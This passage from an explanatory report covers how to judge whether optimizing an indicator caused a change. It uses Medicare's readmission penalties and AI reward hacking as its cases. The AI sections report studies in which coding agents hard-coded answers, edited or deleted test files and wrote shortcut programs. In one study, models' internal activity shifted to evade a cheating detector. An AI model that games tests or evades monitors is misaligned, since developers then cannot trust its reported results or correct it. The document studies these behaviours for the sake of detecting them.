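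Wadhera and colleagues allowed for this by also counting deaths within 45 days of *admission*, a window that does not depend on when the patient leaves. The abstract of their paper mentions only that these deaths showed no significant increase after penalties began. The fuller text in IDSE also gives the results after the law passed:

| Condition | Before the law | After the law | After penalties began |
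|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.15 points | +0.42 | +0.32 |
| Pneumonia | +0.05 | −0.15 | +0.14 |
| Heart attack | −0.24 | −0.35 | −0.44 |

The increase in deaths among heart failure patients was significantly larger after the law than before it (P = .01), but the increase after penalties began was not (P = .06). Counting from admission therefore removes the evidence of harm for pneumonia but not for heart failure.

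The study by Khera and colleagues shows a hint of the same pattern. Heart failure deaths in hospital had been falling by 0.014 points a month. The decline almost stopped after the law, a statistically significant change, and resumed once penalties began. Adding the slopes for deaths in hospital and after discharge gives a combined rate that fell by 0.010 points a month before the law, rose by 0.008 a month between the law and the penalties, and fell by 0.008 a month after that. This sum is rough because the two rates come from slightly different groups of patients. When Khera and colleagues tested combined deaths directly, they found no change at either date. Heart attack deaths in hospital also stopped falling for the same 30 months, even though heart attack patients did not die more often after discharge. An incentive to avoid readmissions does not obviously explain why the decline in deaths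 during the first stay stalled.

Hospice care also moves deaths out of the hospital. Khera and colleagues found that 45.3% of the heart failure patients who died without any further acute care had gone from the hospital to a hospice, and that such discharges were increasing. Many of these deaths were expected, and the patients might not have wanted another hospital stay. But Wadhera and colleagues found that, among patients not receiving hospice care, deaths after heart failure and pneumonia were falling before the law and rose significantly afterward. Hospice care can therefore explain many of the deaths but does not seem to explain the change in trend. Patients outside hospices may also have become more likely to decline life-prolonging treatment, which billing records would not show.

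### Adjusting for how sick the patients were

The research teams also adjusted for severity in different ways. Wadhera and colleagues used inpatient records and kept the number of diagnoses constant when the billing form expanded in 2011. Khera and colleagues also used outpatient and physician claims, and counted all the diagnoses on them. Recording more diagnoses lowers an adjusted death rate, just as it lowers an adjusted readmission rate.

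The choice of adjustment could matter a great deal. The unadjusted heart failure death rate after discharge rose by 1.8 percentage points between 2006 and 2014. Over nearly the same years, the adjusted rate rose by about 1.3 points according to Wadhera and colleagues and 0.6 according to Khera and colleagues. As with readmissions, the larger correction is better only if patients had really become sicker.

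The average hospitalized patient can also become sicker in ways that diagnosis codes don't record. Suppose 12 of 100 heart failure patients die, and doctors begin treating the 10 healthiest, whose risk is 2%, outside the hospital. The death rate among the 90 still hospitalized is 13.1%, although no more patients have died. Heart failure admissions per person fell during these years, so this shift probably explains some of the rise. But it could explain an acceleration in deaths only if it sped up around 2010.

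Severity of illness explains the heart failure results better than the pneumonia results. Huckfeldt and colleagues adjusted for at most nine accompanying illnesses, again from inpatient records, and like Wadhera and colleagues they found a large estimate for heart failure. But with the same adjustment, they found no rise in pneumonia deaths. Khera and colleagues also report that limiting the number of inpatient diagnoses made little difference to their results. It remains unclear why Wadhera and colleagues found such a large increase for pneumonia.

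Khera and colleagues note that Wadhera and colleagues did not find the increase again in their 2019 study, which counted all returns to hospital and reported no change in monthly mortality for these conditions from 2012 to 2015. This weakens the claim that penalties made deaths rise from October 2012 on, but it doesn't show whether deaths rose in 2010, when hospitals first learned of the program.

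### How a coding instruction raised two death rates at once

A death rate depends on which patients are counted in the group, even though each death is a clear event. In 2017, pneumonia and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease, seemed to become more deadly. MedPAC traced at least part of this apparent increase to a coding instruction that the American Hospital Association had published in the third quarter of 2016.

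Many patients have both a flare-up of COPD and a lung infection. Hospitals had classified these patients by whichever condition was the main reason for the admission. The new instruction essentially required hospitals to classify all of them as COPD. COPD admissions rose by 71,000 in a year, and pneumonia admissions fell by 50,000.

Reclassifying patients from one diagnosis to another can raise the death rates for both if those patients' risk of death lies between the two averages. Suppose the death rate is 16% among 1,000 pneumonia patients and 8% among 1,000 COPD patients. The hospital reclassifies 200 of the pneumonia patients, whose risk is 11%, as COPD patients.

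| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 160 deaths in 1,000 (16%) | 138 deaths in 800 (17.25%) |
| COPD | 80 deaths in 1,000 (8%) | 102 deaths in 1,200 (8.5%) |
| Both | 240 deaths in 2,000 (12%) | 240 deaths in 2,000 (12%) |

The 200 patients were healthier than the average pneumonia patient but sicker than the average COPD patient. Moving them from the pneumonia group to the COPD group therefore raises the death rate in both groups, even though the same 240 people die.

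MedPAC offers this as one possible explanation, and the actual figures fit it. MedPAC's unadjusted death rate for the two conditions combined was 14.0% in 2016 and 13.9% in 2017. Someone who looked only at the separate rates could have blamed the readmission penalty, which covers both conditions, for a rise in deaths that did not occur. At the end of 2017, another revision again allowed hospitals to list pneumonia as the main diagnosis for these patients.

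The instruction came too late to affect the studies by Wadhera and colleagues or the 2018 study by Khera and colleagues, whose data end by March 2015. But Wadhera and colleagues cite evidence that hospitals were already recording more of the most severely ill pneumonia patients as having sepsis or respiratory failure. That would leave healthier patients in the pneumonia group and lower its death rate, so it cannot explain the rise they found. It still makes any pneumonia trend from these years hard to interpret unless the evaluator includes all the diagnoses patients might have moved between.

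### Where the dispute stands

Later reviews did not settle the matter. In 2022, *Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States* listed another study, by de Lancer Julnes and Choi, that found higher adjusted mortality during the penalty phase in 124,287 records of heart failure patients. *Improving implementation of evidence‐based therapies for heart failure*, from the same year, called the results conflicting and some of them very concerning. In 2023, *Unplanned 30-day readmissions, comorbidity and impact on one-year mortality* still referred to an "ongoing debate" about whether efforts to reduce readmissions harm patients.

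The best-supported finding is that heart failure deaths after discharge increased, probably somewhat faster after 2010 than before. It is much less certain that the program caused this, because the trend had turned upward by 2007 and deaths rose by similar amounts at hospitals with and without penalties. MedPAC also found that the unadjusted heart failure death rate had returned to its 2011 level by 2017, while the penalties were still in force. For pneumonia, the finding of harm depends on one team's analysis and disappears when deaths are counted from admission. None of the national studies found harm to heart attack patients.

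More analysis of the same billing records may not resolve the question, since nearly every hospital entered the program at the same time. *Improving implementation of evidence‐based therapies for heart failure* suggests that researchers could have tested ways of reducing readmissions before hospitals adopted them widely, for example by assigning whole hospitals at random. If Medicare had begun the penalty at a random half of hospitals, each half would have treated about 400,000 heart failure patients in 30 months. With a death rate near 9%, chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.06 percentage points between the halves, or somewhat more because hospitals differ. An effect of 0.22 percentage points would probably have been visible before Medicare extended the penalty to the rest of the country.

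## Testing whether the optimization caused the change

An indicator can change for reasons unrelated to the optimization. Heart failure deaths were already rising before Congress created the HRRP, and they kept rising afterward. To attribute a change to the program, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without it. The estimate can come from the earlier trend, a comparison group, differences in the strength of the incentive, or random assignment, with each method ruling out more alternative explanations than the one before.

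### Comparing before and after

The simplest method compares an outcome with its earlier trend, as Ody and colleagues did when they estimated that readmissions fell by an extra 1.35 points. But the estimated effect of the HRRP then includes the effects of everything else that changed after the law passed.

In *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Increase or Decrease Mortality?*, a post for the health economics institute Penn LDI, Gupta describes two changes that could have raised the death rate after 2010 even if the penalty harmed no one. If healthier people leave traditional Medicare for Medicare Advantage, the patients who remain in the data are sicker, and more of them die. Medicare's auditors can have a similar effect by discouraging hospitals from admitting mildly ill patients.

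The answer also depends on when hospitals could have begun to respond. CMS announced the penalty formula in August 2011. *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?* (Ziedan and Kaestner, 2021) criticizes studies that measure the response from March 2010, when hospitals did not yet know whether they would face a penalty. If hospitals waited for the formula, readmissions began to fall too early for the penalty to explain all of the decline. But CMS had published readmission rates since 2009, so a hospital with a high rate had some warning.

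### Comparison groups that start at a different level

A comparison group helps because a general trend should affect both groups. But a difference-in-differences estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the program, which is unlikely when one group starts much higher.

Suppose a new discharge checklist, unrelated to any penalty, prevents one in ten readmissions everywhere.

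| Group | Before | After | Change in points | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted conditions | 20% | 18% | −2 | −10% |
| Comparison conditions | 10% | 9% | −1 | −10% |

Subtracting one change from the other gives an apparent program effect of one point, although the checklist worked equally well in both groups and the penalty had no effect.

The HRRP studies had this problem because targeted patients at hospitals facing penalties started with higher readmission rates than either of the usual comparison groups. Ody and colleagues therefore estimated how much more the rate fell each year among targeted patients than in each comparison group, in both percentage points and percent, using only the first nine diagnoses on each claim. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets, and a negative number means the comparison group improved more.

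| Comparison group | Extra fall in points | Extra fall in percent |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted conditions at the same hospitals | 0.22 (0.07 to 0.36) | 0.5% (−0.4% to 1.3%) |
| Targeted conditions at exempt hospitals | 0.07 (−0.26 to 0.41) | −0.1% (−2.2% to 1.8%) |

Measured in percentage points, targeted conditions improved significantly more than untargeted ones, by 0.54 points over 30 months. Measured as a relative change, the extra improvement over the same period was 1.2%. That is about 0.25 points from a starting rate of 20.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The interval around this estimate includes effects of nearly 0.7 points, so the relative result weakens the evidence for the program but doesn't show that it failed.

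Comparing percentage changes suits a cause like the checklist, which prevents a fixed share of readmissions. If a cause instead prevents one readmission per 100 patients in every group, percentage changes are misleading and the correct comparison is in percentage points. Researchers can check on which scale the groups' trends were parallel before the program began, and report results on both scales if the earlier data don't make this clear.

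The exempt hospitals are a poor comparison for other reasons. They are critical access hospitals, which have at most 25 acute care beds, are mostly rural, and are paid based on their costs. Gupta calculates that they treat only 2% of heart attack patients and 10% of pneumonia patients. In his 20% sample of Medicare claims, the average critical access hospital had one heart attack patient a year. These small numbers help explain the wide intervals in the table's second row.

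Other researchers compared targeted patients with Medicare patients who had gastrointestinal illness. *Impact of the Medicare hospital readmissions reduction program on vulnerable populations* found that readmissions in the two groups had fallen at about the same rate before 2012, which seemed to support the comparison. Ziedan and Kaestner applied a stricter test. If the same outside influences affect both groups equally, then when a hospital's gastrointestinal readmission rate changes by one point, its targeted rate should also change by one point. This did not hold for any of the three targeted conditions, so similar average trends were not enough to make the groups comparable.

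Researchers can also match each patient affected by a program with a similar patient who was not. Often several patients match equally well, and the choice among them can change the result. For example, a patient in the program who was not readmitted might match two patients outside it in age and health, only one of whom was readmitted. A pairing with the readmitted patient suggests that the program helped, while a pairing with the other suggests no difference. In *Robust policy evaluation from large-scale observational studies*, Islam, Morshed and colleagues (2026) calculate the highest and lowest test results that any set of equally good pairs could give, and accept a conclusion only if both support it.

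They used the method to test whether the HRRP had caused more patients to be readmitted to a different hospital from the one that discharged them, as happens in about a fifth of Medicare readmissions. In California records from 2010 to 2014, they found that it had not. Their article replaces an earlier version that also checked every possible pairing, which the journal retracted because an error in calculating the p-value had led to the wrong conclusion about the program.

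### When the program also affects the comparison group

Hospitals use the same discharge system for patients with different diagnoses and insurers. If the program leads nurses to phone every patient, the comparison group improves too, and subtracting its improvement understates the program's effect.

*Patient Readmission Rates For All Insurance Types* (2019), by Enrico Ferro and colleagues, looked for such spillover among patients with Medicare, Medicaid and private insurance. After the penalties began, readmissions for the targeted conditions fell faster among Medicaid patients too, although their readmissions did not count toward the penalty. In a summary by BIDMC (2019), the Boston hospital where Ferro worked, he suggests that efforts aimed at Medicare patients had spilled over. But another cause could have lowered readmissions in both groups. Neither explanation easily accounts for privately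 insured patients aged 45 and over, whose readmission rates held roughly steady between 2010 and 2014 in the study of vulnerable populations. However, their rates were lower to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

Ziedan and Kaestner show how large the error from spillover can be. If the penalty changes targeted readmissions by β and comparison readmissions by π × β, subtracting the second change from the first gives (1 − π)β. Suppose the penalty really lowers targeted readmissions by one point. If comparison readmissions fall by half a point, π is 0.5 and the estimate is half a point, half the true effect. If staff neglect the comparison patients and their readmissions rise by a quarter of a point, π is −0.25 and the estimate is 1.25 points. Shifting effort away from comparison patients therefore makes a program look better in this kind of study. An evaluator should look at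 the change in each group before subtracting.

Ody and colleagues could not resolve the problem for the HRRP. They concluded that the program either had no effect or reduced readmissions for everyone, by roughly half as much as earlier studies had estimated.

### Regression to the mean

Comparing hospitals that Medicare penalized with those it did not can be misleading, even though it seems more direct. Medicare chose the penalized hospitals by their past readmission rates, and some of those rates were high because of bad luck. Such luck usually does not last, so those rates would tend to fall toward their normal levels even without a penalty. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

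If every hospital had a true readmission rate of 20% and treated 400 patients in the period that determines penalties, chance alone would spread the observed rates with a standard deviation of two points. The penalized hospitals, those above the average, would have a mean rate of about 21.6%, and the rest about 18.4%. In the next period, both groups would return to about 20%. The penalized hospitals would seem to have improved by 3.2 points relative to the others, although no hospital had changed anything. The actual error is smaller because real hospitals have different true rates and larger patient numbers reduce the role of luck.

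Ody and Cutler describe how Joshi and colleagues measured regression to the mean in 2019. Joshi and colleagues pretended that the HRRP had begun three years earlier and sorted hospitals by their readmission rates before that date. The hospitals with high rates then improved, even though there was no program. They estimated that regression to the mean explained between 74% and 86% of the apparent extra improvement at penalized hospitals. The remaining improvement was about 0.35 percentage points, or one avoided readmission in 300 admissions.

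*Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* examined changes in hospitals' readmission ratios from 2016 to 2019, after the first penalties, and still attributed 35% to 48% of the declines, depending on the condition, to regression to the mean. The association between incentives and improvement remained after correcting for this effect.

An evaluator can avoid the error by using one period to sort the hospitals and another to measure their starting rates. AI developers need the same precaution. If a developer retrains a model because it failed unusually many tasks in one test run, the model's score will probably rise somewhat in the next run even if the retraining was useless.

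### Comparing stronger and weaker incentives

Almost every large hospital faced some risk of a penalty, but the risk varied widely. Gupta used this variation in the most informative study of the program. He estimated each hospital's probability of exceeding the penalty threshold from its performance in 2006–07, before the law and before the period that determined the first penalties, so a run of bad luck in 2009 did not raise the estimate. If the penalty changed hospitals' behavior, outcomes should have changed more at hospitals where this probability was higher.

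In the version published in 2021, Gupta found that hospitals' responses to the penalty explained two-thirds of the fall in readmissions, as well as a fall in heart attack deaths. Better care produced about half of the fall in readmissions, and selective admission of returning patients produced the rest. If half of the penalty's effect was better care, a fall of three points would consist of about one point from better care, one from selective admission, and one unrelated to the penalty. Hospitals both improved care and gamed the readmission rate, so a fall in deaths does not rule out gaming.

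The evidence for selective admission comes from emergency departments. Readmissions count only against the hospital that first discharged the patient, so a hospital is not penalized for admitting another hospital's returning patient. An earlier summary of the work, *The Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (2018), reports that hospitals under pressure became much less likely to readmit their own returning patients and more likely to keep them under observation. They made no corresponding change in how they treated other hospitals' returning patients. Auditors, billing rules and trends in medical practice should have affected both kinds of patient, so they cannot easily explain the difference.

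This is stronger evidence that hospitals avoided penalties than the national growth in observation stays, which mostly had other causes. It doesn't prove that every avoided readmission was gaming. Better discharge care could have made a hospital's own returning patients less ill, so fewer needed to be admitted.

Gupta also checked readmissions between 31 and 60 days after discharge, which carry no penalty, and found a small effect that was not statistically significant. These later readmissions should have fallen if readmissions were declining generally, and risen if hospitals were merely postponing readmissions past day 30.

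The treatment records support a real improvement for heart attack patients. Hospitals more likely to be penalized made more use of angioplasty (a procedure to open blocked arteries), coronary care units and medical supplies, and they followed recommended protocols more closely. For heart failure, the only significant change was that hospitals followed protocols less closely. Death rates fit this pattern. Gupta's account for Penn LDI, written before publication, gives a fall in heart attack death rates of about 0.45 percentage points at 30 days and 1.3 points at one year, though the 30-day estimate was significant only at the 10% level. He found no meaningful effect on deaths from heart failure or pneumonia. He included deaths in hospital, so earlier discharge could not distort the results.

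Ziedan and Kaestner dispute the design's assumption that, without the penalty, hospitals with high and low readmission rates in 2006–07 would have followed parallel trends. They rebuilt the analysis and obtained similar estimates, but they also found differences in trends before 2012 for heart attack and heart failure, though not for pneumonia. Gupta's 2018 summary had reported no such differences. Some of the disputed years fall after the law passed, when hospitals may already have been responding, but Ziedan and Kaestner saw differences up to three years before the penalties.

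They propose a different test, based on the penalty formula. The penalty begins to grow once a hospital's readmission ratio, r, exceeds 1. If the penalty reduces readmissions, the relationship between a hospital's old ratio and its later readmission rate should bend at r = 1. Economists call this a *regression-kink design*. It doesn't assume parallel trends, because nothing except the penalty should change abruptly at that point.

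Ziedan and Kaestner applied it to hospitals penalized for only one condition, about 35% of those penalized. They found no significant bend for heart attack or pneumonia, and a marginally significant one for heart failure in 2014. The heart failure estimate implies that an average penalty lowered readmissions by 0.9 points. They concluded that the program had little effect, partly because hospitals struggle to predict which readmissions they can prevent.

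The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ziedan and Kaestner report Gupta's heart failure estimate as 1.0 point for a hospital certain to face a penalty, which is close to their own. The studies disagree on heart attack and pneumonia, for which Gupta found effects of 3.5 and 2.8 points. But a kink test can miss a real response. Hospitals just below the threshold may fear next year's penalty as much as those just above it, and if both groups improve, no bend appears. Ziedan and Kaestner found no sign of a bend at nearby values of r either, but a response that grew gradually with the risk would not produce a sharp bend anywhere.

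Ody and Cutler judged in 2019 that the program probably reduced readmissions slightly, which is still a reasonable reading. The evidence that better care and selective admission contributed about equally is weaker because it comes from only one study.

### Random assignment and repeated AI training runs

Random assignment removes most of these disputes because it makes bad luck, severe illness and outside trends equally likely in both groups, along with influences that no one has measured. Researchers have tested individual methods of preventing readmissions this way. Ziedan and Kaestner cite a review in which only 5 of 16 randomized trials found a significant reduction, and a later trial of a program in Camden, New Jersey, that found none. But Medicare never assigned the penalty at random.

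AI developers can run experiments that Medicare could not. They can train copies of the same model with and without a reward, vary how strongly training optimizes for it, and repeat each version many times. They can also close a known loophole in some runs and leave it open in others.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the strength of optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences and trained smaller proxy models on its ratings. They then optimized answers against the proxies and measured the true reward as well. One of their methods, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, so a larger n means stronger optimization. They found that the true reward approximately followed this curve:

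true reward = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the model's original answers. The coefficient α reflects the initial benefit of optimization, and β reflects how quickly further optimization erodes it. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the curve gives these values:

| d | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
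| True reward | 0 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10. A developer who tested only d = 2.5 and d = 7.5 would see the same true reward at both and might conclude that the extra optimization was harmless. The developer would need to test several optimization strengths to find the peak. The coefficients are illustrative. Selecting the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4, so best-of-n sampling would rarely get past the peak of this curve.

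In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems and rewarded it for passing tests. The model could also earn the reward by overwriting the function that ran the tests. In the control condition, they closed this loophole, so the model could improve only by solving problems. They trained the model ten times in each condition, with the data in a different random order each time. After training, they measured every model's performance with the loophole disabled.

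The control matters because a model may improve a little while it learns to cheat. In one condition, a second AI model judged the answers during training, and the trained model lost reward for answers flagged as suspected cheating. Most runs still ended in reward hacking. Performance was slightly better than before training but far below the control, so a before-and-after comparison would have shown only the small improvement.

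Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that were right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time, with random errors that the model could not learn to exploit. More accurate monitors led to less hacking, as one would expect if the monitoring caused the reduction.

Repeating an experiment is most informative when it includes new runs that were not used to design it. Wong and colleagues built a detector from the model's internal activity in three training runs. When they repeated those runs with the detector in place, the model's internal activity did not shift to avoid detection. In seven new runs, the activity did shift to avoid detection, although the detector still suppressed the hacking. Repeating only the original three runs would have led them to overestimate how well the detector resisted evasion.

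### How many cases a test needs

A well-designed comparison can still be too small. Evaluators commonly accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a chosen size, known as 80% *power*. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of cases needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

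| Change to detect | Cases per group |
|---|---|
| Deaths rise from 7.9% to 8.15% | About 185,000 patients |
| Hidden-test passes fall from 80% to 75% | About 1,090 tasks |

A hospital that discharges 300 heart failure patients a year would need more than 600 years to collect the first group. The size of the change matters most, because halving the change roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

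The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Patients at the same hospital share its doctors and practices, so a study that compares whole hospitals needs more patients. Similarly, if a developer trains one model with a new reward and one without it, testing them on 1,090 tasks can show that the two models differ, but not that the reward caused the difference, because another pair of training runs might differ just as much by chance. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes about nine runs of each kind, and detecting a one-point difference takes about 35.

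Giving both models the same tasks reduces the number needed, because an unusually hard set of tasks affects both. If 10% of the tasks change from pass to fail and 5% from fail to pass, the pass rate falls by five points, and about 470 shared tasks are enough to detect the drop.

### Testing many indicators

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to limit false alarms across many indicators, divides the 5% threshold by the number of indicators. With 20 indicators, each needs a p-value below 0.0025. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real effect. The stricter threshold reduces power, so detecting the fall from 80% to 75% on one of 20 indicators would take about 2,080 tasks per group instead of 1,090.

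The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit equal to its rank × 0.05 ÷ the number of indicators. It then flags the largest p-value that falls below its limit, and all the smaller ones. The table applies both methods to five invented results.

| Indicator | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
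| Security flaws | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Old features that break | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Abandoned tasks | 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Time to finish | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Length of the code | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni flags only the security flaws, while Benjamini–Hochberg flags the first three indicators. Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm, which suits deciding whether to cancel a release. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged indicators, which suits a list of problems for engineers to investigate. The evaluator should choose between them before seeing the results, and can reserve the full 5% threshold for a single main indicator named in advance.

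An effect can pass the corrected threshold and still be small. Wong and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to find features of cheating answers that were associated with mistakes by the AI judge. Printing "All tests passed!" was one of these features, but its correlation with the judge's accuracy was only −0.04.

### When a test finds no significant harm

A statistically insignificant result may mean there was no harm, or that the test was too small to detect it. Suppose 8.0% of 20,000 patients die in one group and 8.2% of 20,000 in the other. The difference is not significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.33 percentage points to a rise of 0.73. If the true rise were 0.7 points, a program covering 400,000 patients would cause 2,800 extra deaths each year. A report that said only "no significant increase" would omit that possibility.

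Correcting for many indicators makes this problem worse, because a stricter threshold leaves more real harm unflagged. An evaluator who wants to show that a change is safe should instead decide beforehand how much harm would be acceptable, and call the change safe only if the whole confidence interval for the harm lies below that limit. With a limit of 0.25 percentage points and a death rate near 8%, this again takes about 185,000 patients per group, even if the change is harmless.

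If none of ten repeated training runs ends in reward hacking, the true share of runs that would do so could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take about 59 runs with no cases.

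## Hidden tests, independent graders and expert review of AI systems

Even a well-controlled comparison needs an outcome that nobody optimized. An early example comes from schools. In the 1990s, Texas used a state test, the TAAS, to rate schools and decide which students could graduate. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared TAAS results with those from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test of the same subjects that had no consequences for students or schools. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth graders' reading scores rose by roughly 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations on the TAAS, depending on the ethnic group, but by only about 0.15 on NAEP. Most of the improvement on the TAAS therefore did not carry over to NAEP, although some of the extra gain could be real learning that NAEP did not measure, since the two tests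 did not cover exactly the same material.

AI developers can make similar comparisons before releasing a system. They can give the system tests it has never seen, have another AI model look for cheating, ask experts to review its work, or observe how it behaves on tasks unrelated to its training.

### Hidden tests from the same collection

The simplest hidden tests are existing tests that the evaluator sets aside. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) used this method on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Each coding agent had ten minutes to work in a folder that held the problem, a file for its solution, some test cases and the script that ran them. The agent could edit all these files, so it could cheat by copying the expected answers into its program or changing the tests. For each problem, Gabor and colleagues held back a random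 30% of the test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent.

They tested three commercial agents. The table shows the results for the 145 problems with sound tests.

| Result | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard-coded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
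| Changed the tests | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Heuristic shortcut | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted the test file | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

A heuristic shortcut is a program that handles many test cases without solving the general problem. Gabor and colleagues do not count such shortcuts as reward hacking, because they could be an agent's best effort, but a shortcut that passes the tests is still proxy gaming. They also found that Gemini deleted the test file only after passing the tests, apparently because it had learned in training to tidy up.

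The other nine problems had faulty tests, some of which rejected valid answers. Codex hard-coded answers for four of them, Claude Code for three and Gemini CLI for two. Some of these problems were almost impossible to pass honestly, so the faulty tests partly explain the higher rates.

Across all 154 problems, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Ten were reward hacks or heuristic shortcuts. The other four were honest attempts; three were too slow and one overlooked an unusual case. Each honest attempt failed only one hidden test, so an evaluator could reduce false alarms by ignoring single failures. But this would also miss some cheating, because agents often combine hard-coded answers with a real solution that passes most of the hidden tests.

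Three heuristic shortcuts by Claude Code passed every test, including the hidden ones, because the tests did not cover the possible inputs well. For example, suppose the right answer to a problem is 0 for nearly all large inputs. A program could calculate the answers for small inputs and always return 0 for large ones. If no test uses a large input with a different answer, the program will pass them all, however the evaluator divides them.

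Even if the collection contains one test that would expose the shortcut, a random split that hides 30% of the tests will leave that test visible 70% of the time, and the agent can then add a special case for it. Gabor and colleagues suggest having an advanced model write a more complete set of tests, which could cover inputs the original collection left out.

Comparing visible and hidden results also cannot identify agents that tried to cheat and failed. Of Claude Code's 30 heuristic shortcuts on the 145 sound problems, 24 failed the visible tests. Those 24 did not raise its score, but similar shortcuts could do so on weaker tests.

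Hidden tests of this kind take little effort to use, since they already exist and a computer can run them. They are also harder to game than an AI grader, which might follow instructions that an agent has hidden in its code.

Gabor and colleagues later ran ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a common setup that replaced hidden tests with an AI grader and checks for edited files. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the newer ones cheated less. But they could also solve more of the problems without cheating, and the researchers could not rule out that cheating had moved to harder tasks.

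### Hidden tests that combine features

The parts of a larger program may work separately but not together, a failure that contest problems rarely show. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) designed the hidden tests in *SpecBench* to find such failures. Its 30 tasks range from a program that reads a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines).

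The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows. A hidden test might join two tables, group the result and filter the groups in a single query. The hidden tests add no new requirements, because the written specification already requires these combinations to work. They are also possible to pass, because each task has a reference program that passes all the tests.

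Zhao and colleagues define the *reward hacking gap* as

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

A program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 55% of the hidden ones has a gap of 43 percentage points. Researchers measured this gap for Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent they ran with several models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6. They also varied the search strategy, which is the method for choosing the draft of the program that the agent tries to improve next.

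Nearly all the agents came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code scored roughly 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones under all three search strategies. In one extreme case, an agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs.

The gap was larger for bigger programs. Its 90th percentile, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. But size predicts the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21), and some small tasks also had substantial gaps.

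Giving agents more steps to improve their programs did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. An agent can keep raising its visible score by fixing one feature at a time without repairing the design that connects the features.

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap between visible and hidden test scores as reward hacking, but honest mistakes can produce one too. Getting features to work together is harder than building each one, so an agent that tried to do both might pass more visible tests than hidden ones. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if many of the failures were honest. The gap is better evidence of how much the visible score overstates the program's quality than of how often agents cheat.

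A third set of tests, each checking one feature, could help separate the explanations. Suppose a program passes 100% of the visible tests, 90% of these new tests, and 60% of the tests that combine features. Ten points of the 40-point gap come from fitting the program to the visible tests. The other 30 come from features that work alone but not together. An engineer would still have to read the code to find out whether the agent deliberately took a shortcut.

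Tests like these take more work to create than a random split. SpecBench has an average of 93 hidden tests per task, and each task also needed a reference program, averaging 19,500 lines. Developers can save effort by taking tests from real software projects, but OpenAI warns that such tests can be too strict. Programmers often write them to confirm one specific change, so they may reject a correct solution that works differently.

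### Independent graders

An independent grader is usually another language model that reads the task and the agent's work and decides whether the agent cheated. It can find problems that hidden tests miss. For example, it can see from the code that a program always returns 0 for large inputs, even if no test covers them. The grader is a held-out indicator only if the developer does not use its verdicts to train the agent.

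Gabor and colleagues found that GPT-5 worked well as a grader on their contest problems. People had confirmed 12 cases of reward hacking among 308 submissions by Codex and Claude Code. GPT-5 missed two of these cases and wrongly flagged three other submissions. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test. The true number of misses could be higher, because people reviewed the submissions that an automatic check had flagged but only a sample of the rest.

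The result also depends on what the grader counts as cheating. GPT-5 flagged 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's submissions for reward hacking, and 25.3% when Gabor and colleagues also counted heuristic shortcuts. Rates from two graders are comparable only if both use the same definition.

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested graders on a wider range of cheating. They combined data from eleven public sources and had six language models grade 5,021 responses from six of those sources. The responses included padded answers, hard-coded solutions, altered test scripts and records of agents using tools. Each model gave every response a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more counted as a flag.

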